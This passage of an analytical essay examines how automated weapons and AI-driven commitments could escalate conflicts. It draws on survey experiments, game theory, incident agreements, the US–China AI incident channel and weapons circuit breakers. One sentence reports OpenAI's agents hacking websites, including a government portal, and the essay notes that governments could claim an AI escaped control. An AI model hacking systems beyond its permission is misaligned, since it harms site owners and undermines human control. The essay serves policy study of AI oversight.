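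Everyone first read a version in which Putin's warning did not mention using nuclear weapons. Members of the public then read one of two versions in which he threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at the first sign that NATO had crossed his red line, while Members of Parliament (MPs) read both in random order. In the human-controlled version, Putin had given this order to his military. In the automated version, artificial intelligence would launch the weapon if Russia's early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft, a much more sensitive trigger than Perimeter's.

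In the first study, Schwartz and Horowitz also told participants whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision. They dropped this detail from the later studies because a real system might include an override and the wording could have exaggerated the difference. The table compares the automated threat with the human-controlled one.

| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
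|---|---|---|---|
| **Participants** | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| **Estimated chance that Russia would carry out the threat** | 12.3 points higher | Higher | 0.6 points higher, not significant |
| **Willingness to back down** | Higher | Higher, not significant | Support for crossing the red line about 9 points lower |
| **Estimated chance of accidental nuclear use** | Over 13 points higher | Higher | 1.6 points higher, not significant |

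In the first study, 20 per cent of those who read about the automated threat strongly opposed crossing the red line, compared with 10.9 per cent of those who read about the human-controlled one. Making the nuclear threat explicit, whether automated or human-controlled, raised the share who thought that Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, from 35 per cent after the vague warning to 56 per cent.

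The MPs' answers fit the steering-wheel argument poorly. According to that argument, automation should make people back down because it makes the threat more believable. The MPs were less willing to cross the line when the threat was automated, yet they put the chance of a nuclear attack at about 39 per cent whether or not it was. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less certain of their estimate when a computer was in charge, or may have thought that an unprecedented automated threat would give them a better excuse to retreat, but they did not test either explanation. Even in the first public study, greater credibility accounted for only a little over a quarter of the effect on willingness to back down.

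These are opinions about an imaginary crisis, and only one sample consisted of people who might influence a real decision. The scenario also removed the main obstacle to such a threat, doubt about whether it is real, by telling participants that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed Putin's order and, in the automated version, that the system was switched on. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) call the effects "meaningful but modest". They acknowledge that a real government might bluff to frighten its rival without running the risk, but argue that a rival may hesitate even if it only half believes the claim. The game of chicken supports this argument, since a one in ten chance of retaliation was enough to deter B.

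The experiments are therefore some evidence that a government could gain from giving up its ability to call off a threat. They are weaker evidence about patrol craft, since Schwartz and Horowitz leave threats with conventional weapons to future research.

### The race to commit first

If the first state to commit wins, each state has a reason to commit quickly. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that this can lead to disaster among agents he calls consequentialists, who choose only by the expected results of their actions. Such an agent picks the best option it has, even if someone maliciously arranged for all its options to be bad. If A has already committed to strike, a consequentialist B gives way, because losing 6 is better than losing 10. A can predict this, so it commits early.

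B could protect itself by becoming known as a state that always strikes back at anyone who tries this. But B would have to make that commitment before A made its own. The race to commit first can therefore begin before the crisis, when the craft are deployed, or even earlier, when they are designed and each government knows less about what the other will do.

Suppose that news of a commitment takes one day to reach the other side. Each state plans to commit at a random moment within a thirty-day period, unless it first learns that the other has committed. The chance that both commit before either finds out is about 7 per cent, and the average loss for each state is about 3. If they choose a moment within the first five days instead, the chance that both commit rises to 36 per cent and the average loss to 5.2. Both would lose nothing if neither committed.

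Automation could make this worse, because changing a line of software may take an hour while the rival's intelligence service needs months to discover the change. Leaders who write their red lines into their drones' software, as in Critch and Tsimerman's scenario, could make incompatible commitments without knowing it. But real governments give in less readily than Kokotajlo's consequentialists. They resent bullying and sometimes resist it even when doing so harms them greatly, which makes committing early less advantageous. Many of Schwartz and Horowitz's participants did not change their views when they read about an automated threat.

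Clifton suggests building in a fallback, so that two sides whose commitments turn out to clash must first try to settle the matter by some other procedure. He also warns that more credible commitments could make things worse by encouraging threats. Another suggestion is to give an AI system a surrogate goal, so that it responds to a threat of some harmless act as it would to a threat against what its owner values. If A's system gave in as readily to a threat against a worthless decoy as to one against a crewed ship, B could threaten the decoy instead, and A would lose little if B carried out the threat.

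### Commitments that depend on the other side's code

A commitment is less dangerous if it depends on what the other side has committed to. Suppose A and B each submit a program that can read the other's code before acting. Each program holds fire if the other is identical to it and strikes otherwise. The programs match, so both hold fire. If B submits anything else, A's program strikes and B loses at least 6. Neither state has a reason to change its program.

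The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz proposed this solution for the prisoner's dilemma, where it makes cooperation possible in a single round. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) extends it to cases where each side has secrets. The paper also addresses a weakness in the simple version, which would strike an equally peaceful program because its code was written differently.

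The main example is a war over territory. The first country proposes a division without knowing whether the second has a strong army or a weak one. The second could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but they would also discover which of two sites is its weak point. A sneak attack on the weak site would gain the first country 2, and one on the other site would lose it 3. If either site is equally likely to be the weak one, an attack would lose the first country 0.5 on average, so it doesn't attack. After an inspection, it would attack the weak site and gain 2. The second country therefore keeps the inspectors out. If the first country thinks a strong army is unlikely enough, it offers too little, and the two go to war if the army is strong.

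A conditional device would reveal the second country's strength only to a device committed to the agreed division and to leaving the weak point alone. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that with such devices any possible set of average payoffs can be an equilibrium, as long as each side gets at least what it could secure if the other set out to punish it. In the chicken table, that minimum is −6. Peace meets this condition, but so does extortion, where A always strikes and B always gives way.

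DiGiovanni and Clifton say that such abilities are beyond current systems. For rival militaries, the first difficulty is secrecy. Schwartz and Horowitz think states are very unlikely to share the source code of an automated launch system, because an enemy might find a weakness in it. Clifton describes a possible solution, in which copies of two AI systems inspect each other and report back only what their owners need to reach a bargain. A and B could run the copies on a sealed computer, but each would have to trust that the other had not tampered with it.

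B would also need to know that A's craft were running the code it had read, and that A would not replace it the next day. If the craft used machine learning, B might not be able to predict what they would do in an untested situation, even with the right code. A fixed rule like "answer every launch within two seconds" would be much easier to check.

States could instead promise one another not to build such devices. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* reports that there are no agreed definitions or limits for the use of AI in nuclear operations. Schwartz and Horowitz favour a binding ban on automated nuclear launch, although they expect compliance to be extremely hard, perhaps impossible, to verify. They argue that with a formal promise, a government caught cheating would at least face worse consequences.

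## Whether better communication would have prevented the war

A practical way to choose between the labels is to ask whether a clear, truthful and timely message would have stopped the shooting. If so, the two sides mainly lacked information about each other, which suggests miscoordination. If the other side would have disbelieved the message, or believed it and kept shooting, that suggests conflict.

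Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) defend the distinction behind this test in *Institutional AI*. They adopt Hammond and colleagues' categories and describe miscoordination as a "proper failure", in which agents don't reach their objectives. They expect communication standards, shared conventions and better error handling to reduce it. Conflict, they argue, comes from agents pursuing their own gain, and technical standards don't remove that incentive. They would instead change the payoffs by imposing a sanction larger than any gain from breaking the rules.

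In the prisoner's dilemma version of the patrol example, a state that strikes alone gets 1 instead of 0, so any penalty above 1 removes the temptation to break the peace. But with a penalty of 2, a state that expects an attack would still strike, because it would lose 8 by striking (6 plus the penalty) and 10 by holding. This penalty turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which each side still has to trust the other. Only a penalty above 4 would make holding the better choice whatever the other side did. Someone would also have to detect the breach, judge it and enforce the penalty, and nobody has that authority over two rival states.

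Pierucci and colleagues also describe miscoordination as locally rational policies that together produce a harmful result, and conflict escalation as hostile exchanges that grow through feedback loops. The patrol example fits both descriptions, so their claim about standards doesn't show which remedy the patrols need.

It isn't obvious which side should have sent a message in the patrol example. At second 0, B's craft could truthfully have reported that they had launched nothing, but they had no way to detect that A's software had registered a launch. At second 2, A's craft could have reported an error, but A's software hadn't detected one. A useful message would have to go out routinely. For example, B's craft might broadcast every half second that their launchers were still full. A technical standard could ensure that A's software received and understood this report within two seconds,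 but it couldn't ensure that A had good reason to believe it.

### Why a promise may prove nothing

Suppose B promises to hold fire. Under the base payoffs, if B means it, B wants A to hold too, because B would lose 10 if A struck. If B plans to strike, it still wants A to hold, because it would then lose 1 instead of 6. B therefore has a reason to promise restraint whatever it intends, so A learns nothing from the promise. The game theorist Robert Aumann raised this difficulty in 1990.

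In the patrol example, an attacker gains by lying about its plans because it does better when its target doesn't shoot back. Two drivers making way for an emergency vehicle have no such reason to lie, since each wants the other to know which side they plan to pull over to.

This weakens the test. A might disregard a true promise from B even when B wants peace as much as A does. An observer who applied the test mechanically would then report a conflict between two states that agree on the best outcome.

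B can still make the promise and mean it if it has not yet decided what to do. If A believes the promise and holds, B does best to keep it, since breaking it would lower B's payoff by 1. This is only a partial reply because it doesn't help when B has already decided. Patrol craft are close to that case because B's government wrote their rules months earlier. A promise between governments that are still writing the rules should therefore be more credible than a promise between craft already following them.

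A promise to hold is also informative if some attackers would refuse to make it. Suppose A thinks there is a 75 per cent chance that B will hold, but needs 80 per cent. If B would make the promise whatever it planned to do, the chance stays at 75 per cent. If one in four attackers would refuse to lie, the promise raises the chance to 80 per cent. If A starts at 50 per cent, three in four would have to refuse for the promise to have the same result.

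After a sensor alarm, A needs much stronger evidence that B has not attacked. In the crisis where an alarm means a 91 per cent chance of a real attack, a report that B's launchers are still full should persuade A to hold fire only if at most about one attacker in forty could fake it. B might provide such a report with a device that A had inspected and that stopped transmitting when a launcher fired.

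The test therefore works better if it distinguishes plain statements from statements that the other side can check.

| What would have stopped the shooting | What this suggests |
|---|---|
| A plain, true statement | Miscoordination |
| Only a true statement that the other side could check | Enough opposed interest to make lying worthwhile, though both sides may still have preferred peace |
| No statement, even if both sides had known all the facts | Conflict |

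The message also has to be a report or a reassurance, not a threat, because a threat can stop a fight even between parties with sharply opposed interests, as in the game of chicken.

### Incident agreements

Diplomats call arrangements for exchanging such reassurances confidence-building measures. In *AI and International Security*, a report for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, Puscas describes them as flexible tools, "shaped by common interests", for reducing ambiguity and mistrust. They may include exchanges of information, inspections, rules for how forces behave near each other, and limits on what they do.

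According to Horowitz, the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union was meant to prevent naval encounters from escalating when one side misunderstood what kind of ship it had met or why the ship was there. The two navies notified each other and shared information, which he thinks reduced the risk of accidental conflict, "albeit mildly".

The agreement assumed that both navies wanted to avoid an accidental fight, though they otherwise remained rivals. It relied on people, who could not have kept up with a shot every two seconds but can give notice in advance. If B tells A on Monday that it will test flares on Wednesday, A's engineers have two days to adjust their software. But B could cheat by describing preparations for an attack as a flare test, which would leave A's craft less ready to respond.

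Horowitz proposes a similar Autonomous Incidents Agreement for military systems that use machine learning. It would give states a forum for sharing information about such systems, especially those they have deployed. It could build on existing talks between the United States and China about incidents at sea. One reason for the agreement is that a state will find it hard to show that its software's mistake was an accident.

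He expects the agreement to work best in peacetime. If B promised to keep people in control, A would have trouble checking, because a craft that waits for a supervisor's approval may look exactly like one that doesn't. B could also attack on purpose and report it as an accident.

B might still have a reason to report honestly. Suppose that B gains 1 from a strike that A leaves unanswered and loses 6 if A fires back, and that A doesn't reply when it believes a report of an accident. B then gains 1 by striking deliberately and calling it an accident. If A discovers the lie and never believes B again, each real accident afterwards leaves B with −6 instead of 1, a difference of 7. B is therefore worse off lying if it expects an average of more than one-seventh of an accident over the rest of the agreement. A state with unreliable weapons has the most to lose from a reputation for lying. But the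 calculation assumes that A discovers the lie and that B still cares about later incidents, which it may not if it expects to win the war with its first strike.

Horowitz also warns that disclosure could reveal a state's capabilities, or help its rival build more reliable and therefore more effective systems. In the patrol example, if A explained how its software mistook sunlight for a launch, B might be able to improve its own software. A would benefit if B's craft made fewer mistakes, but would lose if they also became better at fighting. Horowitz thinks states would most easily agree on measures that improve safety without improving capability, as coded locks on nuclear weapons did, though he says it is unclear how this would work technically for AI.

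### The US–China incident channel

The United States and China have agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, but it appears to be unfinished. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the White House announced the channel on 25 September 2026, together with a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was to meet by November. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's term for AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) likens the channel to a nuclear hotline and quotes both governments' announcements. The American one refers to "SI incidents" and the Chinese one to "AI incidents". Neither quoted sentence defines an incident or mentions weapons.

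In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US and China were still setting up the channel, which would let each promptly warn the other about serious incidents, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* reported that the details still had to be worked out when Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, gave 27 November as the date of the next round of the dialogue.

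Such a channel is too slow for the patrol example. If officials needed five minutes to reach each other and nobody else intervened, the craft would have fired about 150 shots by then. The channel could be more useful in the slower crisis that follows, when leaders are deciding whether the other side meant to attack. It could also help after a cyber intrusion that looks like preparation for war.

The channel assumes that both governments want to avoid a misunderstanding and will believe at least some of each other's warnings. A government could abuse the channel by blaming a deliberate intrusion on an AI system that had escaped its control. Daily Sabah mentions incidents in which OpenAI's agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government portal. These incidents have made that explanation more plausible, whether or not it is true.

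*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking. With regular contact, each government could compare the other's reports of minor incidents with its own evidence. By the time of a serious incident, it would have some basis for deciding whether to believe the other side.

A separate understanding between Trump and Xi could affect the craft more, if it applied to them. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's claim that the two leaders agreed to involve humans in military decisions that use AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes him as saying that this covered "any military decisions", and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The first phrase would rule out A's two-second reply,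 but the second might allow it, since few people would call one craft's return fire a major military action.

China's official news agency, Xinhua, reported more generally that Xi had called for the two countries to keep AI under human control. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement after the talks included the military understanding. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

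It is also unclear whether the two militaries want to slow down. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces have sought to use AI to make decisions faster and act before their adversaries. If both sides value speed for this reason, the communication channel does not remove their incentive to act first.

### Circuit breakers for weapons

An automatic pause could act as fast as the weapons. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law proposes one based on stock-market circuit breakers, which stop trading when prices move too quickly. American exchanges first adopted breakers for the whole market, then added breakers for individual stocks after the flash crash of 2010 exposed the limits of the market-wide ones.

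The proposed military version would measure escalation by factors such as growth in the number of combatants, the spread of fighting to new fronts and the variety of weapons in use. If fighting escalated too quickly, autonomous weapons and AI systems that advise commanders would pause or scale back offensive action. Surveillance would continue so that commanders could see what was happening. Because there is no central authority, an international treaty would require every party to build the mechanism into its systems.

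In the patrol example, suppose A's software stops its craft from firing for sixty seconds after it counts three launches within ten seconds, including A's own. It counts the supposed launch at second 0, A's shot at second 2 and B's reply at second 4. A's craft then stop firing, and the exchange ends after two real shots instead of thirty. The pause lasts until second 64, by which time both supervisors can give orders.

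The pause depends on both governments using the time to stop, though neither has to believe a promise. Under the base payoffs, B has no reason to attack craft that are holding fire, because a lone strike lowers its payoff by 1. In the prisoner's dilemma version, the same strike raises its payoff by 1. The governments' behavior after the pause is therefore evidence about their interests. If both learn the facts and order their craft to resume fire, poor communication is no longer a good explanation for the fighting.

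An aggressor could exploit the pause by staying below the threshold, for example by occupying the fishing ground with unarmed boats. It could also trigger the pause deliberately. If A secretly disabled its own mechanism and fired three quick shots, B's craft would have to hold fire for a minute, and in that time just one of A's craft could fire thirty more.

The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law acknowledges that a pause could favour aggressors. It suggests designing the measure to detect subtler forms of aggression and allowing defenders to respond in proportion. But in the patrol example, every response is proportionate to the shot before it, so this exception could let the exchange continue. The Center also argues that a short-term tactical defeat may be worth accepting to stop a skirmish from becoming a larger war. This argument is persuasive if the defender can survive the defeat,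 but much less so if the first salvo would destroy its fleet.

### If only one side can stop

The Center objects more generally to relying on human oversight. It argues that a person who supervises one side's systems may only delay escalation unless every side has an effective way to halt. Human intervention might even make matters worse, as it did in the flash crash, when investors sold and drove prices down further.

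Whether the objection holds depends on the other side's rules. B's craft fire only when they detect a launch, so if A's craft stop, B's craft answer the last shot and then stop too. If B alone had the automatic pause, its software would end the exchange after three shots: A's at second 2, B's at second 4 and A's at second 6. Even a supervisor who can't act until second 60 can end the exchange by not answering the thirtieth shot.

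A one-sided halt also gives the other side better evidence than a promise does. If A stops while B keeps attacking, A loses 10 instead of 6, so a state that meant to keep fighting would have a reason not to stop. B's supervisor might dismiss a message that the first shot was a mistake, but she can see that A's craft haven't fired for a minute. This isn't conclusive, because A might be reloading or its craft might have broken down. Still, a delay that gives her time to notice the pause can help prevent further fighting.

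The objection is right if B's rule is to keep firing at any craft that has attacked until it sinks. If A paused, it would then just lose its fleet. The objection is also right if B wants a war and welcomes the chance to shoot at craft that don't shoot back. Before deploying the craft, the two governments could at least tell each other whether their systems stop when the other side stops. Either might lie, but a government that wanted peace would have good reason to tell the truth.

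### What an investigator would need

Investigators could test some of these possibilities by rerunning A's software on the original sensor data with an added report that B's launchers were full. If the software then held fire, a better message could have prevented the first shot. Historians can't test wars that people started this directly, because they can't replay a general's decisions in July 1914 with one extra telegram. If the system can respond differently to the same input, as a language model can, investigators would have to repeat the test many times and report how often it fired.

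They would need records from both sides.

| Record | What it could establish | What would point towards conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor logs | What each craft detected, and how certain its software was | One side launched deliberately or faked a signal |
| Rules in force | Which replies the software allowed, and who had approved them | A government accepted a known danger to gain an advantage |
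| Messages sent | What each side said, when it arrived and whether the other system used it | A true and checkable message arrived in time, but the receiver attacked anyway |
| Alternatives refused beforehand | Which pauses, inspections or slower rules someone had proposed | A government refused them to keep an advantage over its rival |

Pierucci and colleagues' monitoring system would use action logs and communication records, which an outsider can check without examining how an agent reasons. Investigators could learn from these records that A's craft ignored a message, but not whether A's engineers had never programmed the craft to read it or A's government had ordered them to disregard it. They would also need the craft's rules and the reasons for them.

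Even the order of the shots could be in dispute. If A fires at second 2 and B replies at second 4, but B's clock is three seconds slow, B's log would record the reply at second 1, before the shot that provoked it. The investigators would have to compare the two clocks to determine who fired first.

Each government would hold only part of the evidence and might keep it secret to protect its weapons. If only A shared its files, investigators could find out whether A's software would have accepted a message from B, but not whether B would have told the truth. Before deployment, each government could give a neutral body a digital fingerprint of its software, a short code calculated from a file that changes if anyone alters the file. The fingerprint would not reveal the software's rules, but investigators could later use it to check whether the government had handed over the version it had registered.

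Records of refused alternatives may be the hardest to obtain, since they include private advice as well as diplomatic proposals. Suppose B had offered to fit its craft with devices that report launches, and to let A inspect them, if A did the same. A might have refused because the inspections would expose a weakness in its craft, which would be a problem of private information, or because it wanted to keep the option of a surprise attack, which would be much stronger evidence of conflict. If B never made the offer because neither government had thought of it, and the replay shows that a launch report would have prevented A's first shot, miscoordination is the better explanation.
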